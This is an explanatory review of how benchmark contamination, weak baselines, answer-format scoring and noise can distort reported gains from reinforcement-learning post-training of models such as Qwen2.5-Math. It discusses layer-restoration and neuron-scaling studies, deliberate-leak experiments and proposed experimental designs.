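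More generally, a memory may not be confined to a few layers. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout their training, discusses 2024 experiments in which Huang and colleagues swapped internal states between models. They found that verbatim memorization requires substantial repetition and can't be attributed to specific weights alone, because it depends on the model's general language ability. If so, a small set of layers might still trigger recall, but it would be unlikely to contain the memorized text by itself.

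### Putting the old weights back

If layers 18–20 trigger recall, undoing their training should reduce recall. To test this, Yan and colleagues restored the original MLP weights in selected layers of the trained model. The table shows accuracy on the suspect problems, in percent.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98 | 88 |
| Trained, layers 21–22 restored | 92 | 78 |
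| Trained, layers 18–20 restored | 86 | 72 |
| Base model | 78 | 50 |

Restoring layers 18–20 removed 12 points of the trained model's 20-point lead over the base model on MATH-500, and 16 points of its 38-point lead on MinervaMath. Accuracy on the stable problems hardly changed. This is better evidence than the patching, because it shows that part of the gain depends on how training changed these MLPs.

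The base model scored 78% on the suspect problems, although by definition it should have failed all of them. Perhaps the prompt or the sampling differed between the two tests. The base model can solve most of these problems without further training, so many of its original failures must have been caused by the test set-up. This fits the evidence that the chat template had lowered its starting score.

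The difference between the two groups of layers is also smaller per layer than in total. Yan and colleagues call layers 18–20 more critical because restoring them lowered scores more, but that test changed three layers and the other changed only two. Per layer, the MATH-500 score fell by 4 points for layers 18–20 and 3 for the other group, and the MinervaMath score fell by about 5.3 and 5.

Some of the damage may come from combining weights from two different models. When Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights only in layers 21–22 and restored all the other MLPs, accuracy on MinervaMath fell to 32%, well below the base model's 50%. They infer that the later layers can't work without the trigger from the earlier ones. The result also shows that a mixture of two models can do worse than either, so a drop in accuracy after a restoration doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost a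 memory. Such damage would most affect problems that the model barely solves, and the suspect group likely contains many of them.

On LiveMathBench the pattern was reversed, and problems that had turned from wrong to right held up better than the stable ones. This should not have happened if borderline problems were always more fragile, so the result is evidence in favour of Yan and colleagues. It is weak evidence, because the untrained model solves fewer than ten of the 100 problems, which leaves very few in the stable group.

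The completion test found almost no sign that the model had memorized MinervaMath, yet restoring layers 18–20 lowered the score there by more points than on MATH-500. If these layers mainly retrieved leaked solutions, restoring them should have had little effect on a benchmark that apparently didn't leak. It seems more likely that they contribute to newly solved problems in general, whether or not the model is recalling the solutions.

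### Turning neurons up and down

Yan and colleagues then worked with individual neurons in the MLPs. Each neuron has an activation *k*, which varies with the text, and a fixed output that makes some tokens more likely. They scored each neuron *i* by

$$s_i=|k_i|\left(1+\lambda\,\frac{|\mathrm{Top10}_i\cap \mathrm{Tokens}(y)|}{|\mathrm{Tokens}(y)|}\right)$$

Here Top10<sub>i</sub> is the ten tokens that the neuron promotes most, *y* is the correct answer, and λ sets how much a match with the answer counts. They selected the ten highest-scoring neurons in a layer and multiplied their activations by a factor α. Setting α to 0.2 suppresses the neurons, and setting it to 3 amplifies them.

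The effect was largest at layer 18, where suppression lowered accuracy on the suspect problems by 3.8 points and amplification raised it by 4.4. Scaling had no consistent effect on the clean benchmark.

These changes are small, and accuracy also varied at other layers. In a scan of all 28 layers, accuracy at one layer well before the supposed anchor ranged from 40.0% to 57.5%, depending on the factor. Every value in the scan is a multiple of 2.5, which is consistent with 40 problems per test. If so, a change of 4 or 5 points in the scan would be about two problems.

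A more serious problem is that the score used to select neurons depends on the correct answer. If the answer is 2, the formula favours active neurons that make the token "2" more likely. Amplifying them should therefore raise the probability of "2" whether or not the model has memorized anything. A test could select neurons using a wrong answer, such as 7, and check whether amplifying them produces 7 about as often.

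One of the examples is ambiguous evidence of recall. The problem asks for an infinite sum of fractions built from Fibonacci numbers, and the correct answer is 2. Yan and colleagues report that the model failed at the normal setting and succeeded only when they tripled the activity of selected neurons. In the successful response, the model writes a program and invents its output, a list of partial sums that pass 2 at the sixth term and reach 2.519. It then states that the sums approach 2. This answer contradicts the partial sums, so it didn't come from them. It may have come from memory, but the amplification may also have produced it, because the neurons were selected partly for favouring the correct token.

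### What the probes add

Yan and colleagues trained linear probes, which are small classifiers, on a model's internal states to tell suspect problems from stable ones. They found that the probes did best at layer 20 and present this as independent support for placing the trigger in layers 18–20.

This support isn't really independent, because the probes were trained on the same labels used in the other comparisons. Mao and colleagues recount a long-running debate over probes, in which John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked in 2019 whether a successful probe reveals what a model contains or has only learned the task from its labels. The labels here record whether training changed the result, and nobody has shown that they also track leakage. A probe could do well on them by detecting which problems the base model found difficult.

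Yan and colleagues say in their ICML 2026 summary that weakening the shortcut reduces suspicious gains on previously seen questions and leaves performance on new questions mostly unchanged. The results from scaling neurons fit this, but the reduction is small, at 3.8 points for layer 18.

Restoring the old weights had a larger effect but didn't remove the whole gain either. With layers 18–20 restored, the model still beat the base model by 8 points on the suspect MATH-500 problems and by 22 on the suspect MinervaMath problems. Either some recall survives the intervention, or part of the gain never depended on recall.

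Weakening any set of active neurons would probably make the model fail some problems it barely solves, so the relevant figure is how many more problems it fails than it would after an equally strong change to randomly chosen neurons.

Despite these problems, the study establishes that training on spurious rewards affected Qwen2.5-Math-7B differently from Llama and OLMo, and that part of the Qwen model's improvement depends on changes to the MLPs in layers 18–20. It also finds that the model's internals differ between problems it newly solved and those it had solved from the start. Retrieval of stored answers would explain these findings, but so would a problem-solving method that training made the model use more often.

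## What happens when benchmark problems are leaked on purpose?

Yan and colleagues had to infer which MATH-500 problems had leaked, because outsiders don't know what Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on. Comparing Qwen with Llama or OLMo doesn't isolate the effect of leakage. The families also differ in architecture, data and training methods, and any of these could explain why one model gains from random rewards and another doesn't.

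Researchers can measure the effect of a leak directly by leaking test problems on purpose. They train two copies of a model in the same way, except that they include test problems in one copy's training data. Apart from chance differences between training runs, any gap between the two copies' test scores is the effect of the leak.

### How many copies it takes

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They took questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, divided them into groups, and inserted each group into the training text 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. They held out another 10,000 questions for comparison. They also removed near-duplicates, because one leaked question could otherwise reveal the answer to another.

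The table shows accuracy in percent. Each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, which the 2022 Chinchilla study found to be the best use of a fixed amount of computation. (The paper gives the third dose as both 32 and 36 copies.)

| Parameters | Not leaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
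| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Leaking four copies of each benchmark problem added about 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the largest. When all the models were trained on the same 7 billion tokens, the effect of four copies grew from 5 points at 124 million parameters to 20 points at 1.6 billion. Experiments on small models may therefore underestimate the effect of a leak on a model with 7 billion parameters.

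Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* that raising scores takes many more leaked copies on MATH-500, which requires a written solution, than on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick the right option. They leaked up to 3,162 copies of the full MATH test set, 5,000 problems with solutions, into the training data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. Scores stayed near those of clean models up to about ten copies, then jumped close to the maximum at around 100.

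For models this small, 100 copies of the test set is a very large amount. At about 1.4 million tokens per copy, they make up roughly 2% of the largest model's training data and a fifth of the smallest model's.

The memorized solutions didn't help when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. No score they report on these altered problems exceeded 0.04%. But the clean models could hardly solve any problems either, so these results don't show what a model with real mathematical ability would do with a memorized solution.

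Schaeffer and colleagues also claim that training on a single leaked copy can reduce the loss on the reference solutions further than unlimited computation on clean data. This loss is lower when the model gives the solutions' tokens higher probabilities. From the trend across model sizes, they estimated that clean training could never bring it below 3.594, equivalent to a typical probability of about 3% per token. Almost all the contaminated models had a lower loss than this, including those that had seen only one copy.

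This result is weak evidence about scores, which hardly moved at that level of contamination. The limit is also an extrapolation from very small models. Part of the lower loss may come from learning the style of MATH solutions, since fine-tuning a clean model on the separate MATH training set also lowered its loss on the test set. A comparison model trained with one copy of other MATH-style problems would have separated this effect from that of seeing the test problems themselves.

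### Why recited solutions break off

To recite a solution, a model has to produce each token correctly, so small risks add up. Schaeffer and colleagues approximate the probability of reciting *T* tokens as

$$P(T)\approx\exp\left(-E\,(T-1)-\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right)$$

*E* is the loss per token that remains no matter how far into the solution the model is. *A* is the extra loss at the start, and α is how quickly that extra loss shrinks as the solution goes on. If *E* is 0.01, it alone limits the chance of reciting a solution to about 37% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. After training on many copies, *E* is close to zero and α can exceed 1. The probability then levels off at exp(−*A*/(α − 1)) as solutions get longer, so the model can recite even a long one.

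Leaked problems raise scores less when the sampling temperature is high. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, and at 1 it samples according to its own probabilities. Scores stayed high up to a temperature of about 0.56. At 1, the score after 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to the level of a clean model. The drop was larger for longer solutions. When the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the largest model, after 316 copies, lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it at 400 tokens.

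Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that sampling at a high temperature separates memorization from real ability. But their models had almost no real ability, which left little to compare memorization with, and a high temperature can also cause errors in solutions that a model works out itself.

### How later training wears a leak down

Bordt and colleagues deliberately leaked benchmark problems early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then kept training it on new text. They measured the additional training in Chinchilla budgets, each 20 tokens per parameter. After one further budget, the leak still gave an advantage at every number of copies tested. After five, the advantage was gone even for problems repeated 144 times.

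In *Train Once, Answer All*, by contrast, the effect of 144 copies was still present after the same five budgets. The effect of the lowest dose also persisted, but the effects of the doses in between did not. The paper suggests that the groups of questions differed systematically, which could also have affected the result for 144 copies.

How far the advantage from leaked problems fades depends on whether the model keeps training on new text. When Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Copies of the problems spread throughout training also had more effect than copies bunched near the beginning or the end.

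A larger model also forgot leaked benchmark problems. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained OLMo-7B and trained it on four copies each of four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then trained it on ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the increase disappeared. About 2 points of the increase remained on two of the benchmarks, and there was no significant effect on the other two.

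They attribute part of the forgetting to weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If γ<sub>i</sub> is the learning rate at step *i* and λ the weight-decay setting, the share of an update from step *t*₁ that remains at step *t*₂ is

$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. Using this weight-decay formula, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. Their small model forgot faster than the formula implies, but the formula leaves out an early update's influence on later ones. It also gives little reason to expect a model to forget a leak near the end of training, when few steps remain and the learning rate is usually low.

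These experiments tested base models before any post-training. A leak that no longer affects the score at that point may still affect it after post-training.

### What post-training brings back

Kocyigit and Yildirim planted five copies of the GSM8K test set early in a round of continued pretraining, and did the same with the test set of MBPP, a collection of Python programming problems. Their base models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. About 60% of the training text was educational web text, and the rest was mathematics and code.

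They then trained the contaminated models and their clean counterparts on the benchmarks' training sets, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. Afterwards, the contaminated models led by more than 2 points in every reported comparison except one, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. The largest lead was about 4 points.

Each lead is uncertain. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so for accuracies between 50% and 70%, the paper's formula gives a 95% interval of roughly ±3.5 to 4 points for a single comparison. That interval may be too wide, because the formula treats the two scores as independent even though both models answer the same problems. The formula also leaves out differences between training runs, which could make the interval too narrow. The agreement across models and benchmarks is more convincing than any one lead.

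Fine-tuning and GRPO seem to bring back different effects of the leak. Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSMPlus, a set of edited GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval's programming problems. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an extra lead only on the leaked benchmarks, which suggests they were recalling the leaked problems. After GRPO, their lead on the leaked benchmarks was in most cases smaller than after fine-tuning, but they also gained a smaller lead on GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that GRPO turned part of the leaked material into more general ability.

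GSMPlus isn't an entirely clean test, because a model that has memorized the steps of a GSM8K solution could reuse them on an edited version. HumanEval is better in this respect, but the code results cover only the larger models. A simpler explanation, which Kocyigit and Yildirim also suspect, is familiarity with the prompt format. The leaked problems appeared in the training text with exactly the prompt later used for testing, so the contaminated models had been trained on thousands of examples in that format, which could help on any test that uses it. Giving the clean models the same number of non-test problems in the same format would have ruled out this explanation.

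They also report that fine-tuning gives larger models a bigger advantage specific to the leaked benchmark, while GRPO gives them a smaller one. This pattern is tentative because they tested only two sizes in each model family.

Schaeffer and colleagues report a fine-tuning result that seems to contradict Kocyigit and Yildirim's. When they fine-tuned their models on the MATH training set, the loss on the test set fell for models with fewer than ten copies of the leaked problems but rose for models with more. They suggest that fine-tuning overwrote some of the memorized solutions, and note that they added the leaked problems during pretraining from scratch instead of continued pretraining. The number of copies may matter as much, since Kocyigit and Yildirim used five, which is within the range where fine-tuning helped in both studies. Kocyigit and Yildirim also compared the accuracy of contaminated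 and clean models, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues compared a model's loss before and after fine-tuning.

### The missing experiment

No known experiment deliberately adds benchmark problems to a base model's training data and then trains the model with random or wrong rewards. Such an experiment would directly test the contamination account. Wu and colleagues argue that spurious rewards help because they bring out memorized answers, but the evidence on MATH-500 comes from comparing existing models, which differ in much more than whether the benchmark leaked.

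The test would need a contaminated and a clean version of the same model, with the same spurious rewards for both. Let *S* be the score on the leaked problems, and compare the two gains:

$$D=\left(S_{\text{leaked}}^{\text{after}}-S_{\text{leaked}}^{\text{before}}\right)-\left(S_{\text{clean}}^{\text{after}}-S_{\text{clean}}^{\text{before}}\right)$$

If random rewards bring out memorized answers, *D* should be well above zero on the leaked problems and near zero on similar problems that the researchers held back. If the gain comes from handling the chat template better or writing more code, both versions should improve by about the same amount, so *D* should be near zero on both sets.

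Existing studies haven't tested formatting rewards alone on a base model with a leak planted in pretraining. Kocyigit and Yildirim planted a leak in pretraining, but their GRPO runs on mathematics gave 2 points for a correct answer and at least 2 more for correct formatting, so their results can't show the effect of formatting rewards by themselves. Wang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can hide a leak from detectors, but they planted theirs while fine-tuning a model that had already been post-trained.

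*From Representation to Readout* (2026) leaked benchmark problems during reinforcement learning. It included 64 MATH-500 problems among the 640 training prompts for Qwen2-7B and held out another 64. After training, accuracy was 17.0% on the included problems and 8.8% on the held-out ones. The gap had grown from 0.9 to 8.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 15.9. This result concerns exposure during reinforcement learning, whereas the dispute over Qwen2.5 concerns exposure during pretraining.

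Mao and colleagues come closest to the missing experiment on the reward side, since they gave random rewards to successive checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model. But they didn't plant a leak, and they tested on newly generated arithmetic. Their results varied so much that the missing experiment would be hard to interpret. At one checkpoint, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but most of that gain came from four of them. Across twelve checkpoints from the same late stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

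Two versions of a model could therefore respond very differently to random rewards even if neither had seen the test, so a single run of each would prove little. Researchers would need many runs of each version, and preferably several independently trained pairs of models, to separate the leak's effect from this variation.

### What this implies for Qwen2.5-Math

The effect of a leak on Qwen2.5-Math depends first on how many copies of MATH-500 it was trained on. *How Much Is Left Matters* reports a median of three matches in OLMo 2's corpus for each problem that had any, which gives a rough idea of how many copies a developer may collect by accident. Most of the matches were in mathematical data, and only 8.1% of the problems searched had a match in the general web text.

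If Qwen2.5-Math saw about as many copies, the results of Kocyigit and Yildirim would suggest an effect of a few points, far less than the 21.4 points that Shao and colleagues obtained with random rewards. But there are reasons to expect a larger effect in Qwen2.5-Math. It is larger than any model in the two from-scratch studies or in Kocyigit and Yildirim's study, and Bordt and colleagues found that a fixed dose of contamination has more effect on larger models. Its mathematical pretraining also came last, so the effect of any copies in that data had less time to fade.

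The model can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 questions from partial text, which also suggests strong memorization. But we can't directly infer the dose of contamination from that rate, because completing the last dozen words of a question is much easier than reciting a whole solution, and none of the three studies of pretraining leaks reports completion rates.

Without the chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when it always chose the most probable token and 68.5% on average over 16 sampled answers. If the model had only weakly memorized the solutions, sampling at a temperature near 1 should have lowered the score much more. So if Wu and colleagues sampled at such a temperature, most of the score must come from solutions that the model has firmly memorized or can work out. If they used a lower temperature, the small drop is weak evidence for this.

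Real leaks can also vary more than planted ones. The three studies inserted the same text each time, while a well-known competition problem may appear on many sites with different wording and several solutions. A model trained on such varied copies might recognize a reworded problem, which Schaeffer and colleagues' models could not do.

The planted leaks were also easy to trigger because the test prompts in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments matched the leaked text exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, is usually tested on MATH-500 with a chat template that suppresses its recall. Training that overcomes the template's effect could bring out more memorized material than these experiments did.

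## How should claims about post-training be read and tested?

Contamination can make reinforcement learning look better or worse than it is, depending on the claim. It could undermine four kinds of claim in the research on Qwen2.5: that a method works without labels, that one method beats another, that reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning, and that it only helps a model use what it already has.

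Methods that train without labels are meant for problems whose answers nobody knows. A leaked benchmark is an especially poor test of them because the model may already have the answers. A higher MATH-500 score may show only that the method makes Qwen2.5 give memorized answers more often, which does not help it solve new problems.

Two methods applied to the same base model start with the same contamination, but its effect on the comparison cancels out only if both bring out the same amount of memorized material. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) retested several published models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Among these, LIMR beat SimpleRL-Zoo by 30.7% to 22.7% on AIME 2024 but lost by 7.8% to 10.7% on AIME 2025. The gaps are only about two problems and one problem, respectively, so neither ranking is secure.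 A paper that tested only on AIME 2024 could still have presented LIMR as clearly better.

### How a leak can hide learning

To claim that training taught a model new reasoning, researchers need to show that the trained model solves problems the base model couldn't solve even with many attempts. They usually test this with pass@k. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) summarizes a result by Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained with RLVR beat their base models at small *k* but do worse at large *k*. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning.

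Contamination can distort this comparison in the base model's favour. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Memorized answers can hide what a model learns in post-training. In a hypothetical case, a base model can't work out a certain problem, but it has memorized the answer and gives it in 2% of its attempts, so its pass@256 is 99.4%. Reinforcement learning then teaches it a method that solves the problem 60% of the time. Pass@1 rises by 58 points, but pass@256 rises by less than one point, so the model seems to have learned nothing new when judged by pass@256. On an equally hard problem that never leaked, the base model might succeed once in 10,000 attempts, which gives a pass@256 of 2.5%. The same training would raise that to almost 100%.

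The base model could even score higher than the trained model at large *k*. If training makes answers less varied, the trained model may stop giving some memorized answers that the base model still produces occasionally. A comparison using Qwen2.5 on benchmarks from before 2025 therefore can't show by itself that reinforcement learning adds nothing.

Lucky guesses cause a similar problem. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one about 23% of the time. Tu and colleagues mention a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which also requires a valid chain of reasoning and often shows larger gains from RLVR. This requirement excludes many lucky guesses but not memorized solutions, which usually contain valid reasoning too.

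Some of Hochlehnert and colleagues' results fit this account. They compared DeepScaleR, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, with the model it started from. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's lead shrank from 9.0 points at pass@1 to 0.2 at pass@10. On AIME 2025, it shrank only from 4.4 to 2.2. A leak of AIME 2024 would produce this pattern, but the two leads at pass@10 differ by only two points, which is less than one problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues also did not find that training consistently lowered pass@k.

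Tu and colleagues also cite studies in which reinforcement learning reached solutions that sampling from the base model did not. A study's pass@k curves are more informative if they show old and new problems separately, whichever side the study supports.

### Starting scores that are too low

A reported gain can also be too large because the researchers tested the base model badly. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and the study that trained on one problem. Most of the papers reported much lower base-model scores than Qwen's own releases or standardized tests did. In quite a few cases, even the trained model's score was below the base model's score from those sources.

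Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. With the higher figure as the baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2. The model trained on the format reward scores about a point below that baseline.

These subtractions combine scores from two different test set-ups. The set-up that gives the untrained model 64.3% might also raise the trained models' scores, so the real gains could be larger. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't retest the trained models. Prabhu also co-wrote the re-evaluation they rely on, so the two sources aren't independent.

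Hochlehnert and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they tested base and trained models with the same software, using settings suited to each model. They averaged scores over ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500 and MinervaMath. The table shows the base model's scores in percent and the gains from post-training in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
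|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 | 17.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | +2.0 | +2.0 | +12.6 | +12.8 |
| LIMR | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 | +17.6 |
| Oat-Zero | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 | +17.1 |
| Alibaba's post-trained version | −5.0 | +2.0 | +18.6 | +17.7 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, a pattern Hochlehnert and colleagues call overfitting. The same pattern would appear if AIME 2024 problems had leaked into the base model's training data, or if training settings had been chosen by their AIME 2024 scores.

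By contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows almost no sign of having memorized MinervaMath, yet its gains there are at least as large as on MATH-500. MinervaMath leaves more room for improvement, but a gain of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 clearly doesn't require recall.

Reinforcement learning can also raise scores on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the general model Qwen2.5-7B, gained 16.4 points on the 2024 exam and 15.7 on the 2025 exam. Qwen2.5-7B had memorized some of the older benchmarks, so a contaminated base model doesn't rule out a real improvement.

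Some published gains disappear when other groups rerun the same benchmark. Open-RS3's developers reported 46.7% on AIME 2024, but Hochlehnert and colleagues got 29.7% and Tu and colleagues got 30.9%. The model that Open-RS3 started from scored 28.7%. All three groups tested the same model on the same exam, so their results must differ because of how they ran the test, not because of contamination.

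Published scores can also be too low. Tu and colleagues retested seven models and got scores that ranged from 15.8 points below the published score to 6.4 points above it. Some papers had reported a single attempt and others an average over many, so part of each difference comes from the choice of measure.

Tu and colleagues add another possible cause, which they call attempt inflation. A model can score higher just by answering more questions. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a version fine-tuned on reasoning examples left 76. On the questions that all the compared models attempted, accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.5%).

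### Answers that the scoring program misses

Even with the same prompt and settings, the scoring program may treat two models differently. Before it can check an answer, it has to find it in the response, and many programs look only inside the box that mathematics prompts ask for. Lyu measured how much this matters by scoring the same responses twice, once with a program from public code and once with a program that also accepts answers stated in ordinary text. The difference between the two resulting gains is the format gain:

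$$\text{format gain}=\text{gain with public program}-\text{gain with second program}$$

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's measured gain from reinforcement learning depended on the grading program. The gain was 30.6 points with a program that accepts only boxed answers. It was 9.8 points with a second program that also accepts answers outside the box, because the base model had often given the right answer without boxing it. With a third program, from Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code, the gain on the same responses was only 1.0 point.

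Across four pairs of base and trained models, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so about 82% of the original gain was format gain. When language models judged a sample of the responses instead, the figure was 77%.

On MATH-500 and GSM8K, by contrast, both the base and the trained models put nearly all their stated answers in the box, and the format gain was close to zero for programs that read answers from it. The gain was also close to zero for a 32-billion-parameter model on the multiple-choice tests. These results make it less likely that misplaced answers explain the gains on MATH-500, though Lyu used different prompts from Shao and colleagues. The results also don't cover responses that never reach an answer, and if training stops a model from rambling, both programs will record a gain.

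A scoring program can also find a correct answer but mark it wrong because the answer is written in different notation. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500. If a model learns during training to use the notation the checker accepts, its score can rise without any improvement in its mathematical ability.

### Keeping the causes apart

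These problems often occur together, but each calls for a different check.

| Cause of a misleading gain | Where it appears | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | On leaked problems | Test the same models on similar unseen problems |
| Weak baseline | On old and new problems | Retest the base model with settings that suit it |
| Answer format | Wherever the models write answers differently | Score the same responses with a second program |
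| Unequal attempts | On any benchmark | Give both models the same number of attempts |
| Noise | On any benchmark, in either direction | Use more problems and repeat the training |

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for claims about post-training. A paper should give the base and post-trained models the same number of attempts, plot accuracy against that number, and use at least three random seeds. It should also screen each benchmark for contamination and include at least one clean test set. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend testing on uncontaminated benchmarks and, where possible, with several model families.

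Contamination screening should come before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues deliberately leaked benchmark questions during fine-tuning, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for up to 280 more steps of reinforcement learning. Their best detection method separated leaked from unleaked problems with an AUROC of 91.5% before this training and did little better than guessing after it. The model's benchmark scores kept rising during it.

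### A worked example

A stronger design tests each combination of old or clean problems with correct or random rewards, and repeats the experiment on a second model family. The numbers in this table are invented and show the gain from training in percentage points.

| Model | Reward | Old problems | Clean problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected of contamination | Correct | 28 | 9 | 19 |
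| Suspected of contamination | Random | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Comparison family | Correct | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Comparison family | Random | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A study that used only correct rewards and old problems would report a gain of 28 points. The other results suggest how to divide that gain. On clean problems, correct rewards add 8 points more than random ones, which estimates what the model learned from information about which answers were right. Random rewards add 1 point on clean problems, which estimates side effects such as better formatting. The remaining 19 points appear only on the old problems, with either reward, and estimate recall.

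The 8-point estimate assumes that random rewards have the same side effects as correct ones. That may not be true of GRPO. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two actions that were equally good on average. It drifted towards whichever action the model had favoured at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not. A random-reward run can therefore strengthen a good habit or a bad one. If it strengthens a bad one, subtracting its result overstates the benefit of correct rewards. Repeating the random-reward run with an algorithm that lacks this bias would show how much the bias affects the estimate.

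The 19-point estimate depends on the stronger assumption that both sets of problems would be equally easy to improve on if nothing had leaked. Real problem sets can badly violate this assumption. When Wu and colleagues removed the chat template from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without further training, its average score rose by 19.7 points on MATH-500 but by only 3.7 on LiveMathBench and 3.4 on AIME 2025. Training that only overcame the template could therefore produce almost the same pattern as the invented example. Some of the MATH-500 increase may be recall, but a model that can solve few problems on a hard test also has fewer points to regain when the template is removed.

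The comparison between benchmarks also depends on whether the effect is measured in points or odds. Removing the template raised accuracy by more than five times as many points on MATH-500 as on either newer set, but it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by similar factors, about 2.3 on MATH-500, 1.7 on LiveMathBench and 2.0 on AIME 2025. A conclusion about recall that holds only in points may reflect the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks.

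Researchers can reduce differences in difficulty between old and clean problems by choosing ones on which the base model scores similarly, but a leak may have raised its scores on the old ones. Scores from people, or from models that weren't trained on the leaked problems, are a better guide to difficulty.

In the example, the comparison model from the second family, when trained with correct rewards, gains 3 points more on old problems than on clean ones, so the old problems may be slightly easier to improve on. Subtracting those 3 points lowers the estimate of recall for correct rewards from 19 points to 16. The estimate for random rewards stays at 19 because the comparison model shows no difference between old and clean problems in that case. This correction works only if the comparison model hasn't seen the old problems and the difference in difficulty affects both families equally. The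 comparison also isn't useful if the model can hardly solve any of the problems.

### A real experiment of this kind

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with this structure, run by a different group from the one that audited Qwen2.5 for memorization. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with correct and random rewards and tested them on mathematics and logic problems. The table shows gains in percentage points. Operation and Counterfactual are two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge.

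| Benchmark | Qwen, correct | Qwen, random | Llama, correct | Llama, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 30.2 | 16.7 | 6.1 | −5.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 31.4 | 14.7 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Operation | 55.2 | 26.4 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Counterfactual | 62.4 | 13.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Random rewards helped Qwen more on Operation than on MATH-500, and they also helped Llama on Operation, although neither model completed any Operation problem from partial text. *Mirage or Method?* concludes that contamination isn't the cause of these gains and that spurious rewards work when a model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k.

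The Operation result is good evidence that random rewards can raise a score without recall of the test, but weaker evidence about why they do. Qwen started at only 27.2% on Operation, and rewarding only the correct format added 10.0 points. A model with a high pass@k and a low ordinary score can solve the problems but often fails to, perhaps because of the prompt or answer format.

The MATH-500 result has a baseline problem. In this study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.8% before training with random rewards and 57.5% after, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same model without that training. Shao and colleagues found no clear gain from random rewards in this model, so the result also seems to depend on the training set-up.

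The old problems are mathematics and the clean ones are logic, and the study trained separately on each. The comparison between them therefore varies the subject and training data as well as the likelihood of a leak.

### How many problems are enough?

Even a well-designed comparison can fail if it has too few clean problems. For a score based on one attempt at each of *n* problems, the standard error is

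$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the model's accuracy. At 30% accuracy, the standard error is about 8.4 points on the 30 problems of an AIME and 2.0 points on 500 problems. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 14% to 46% for the AIME and from 26% to 34% for the larger set.

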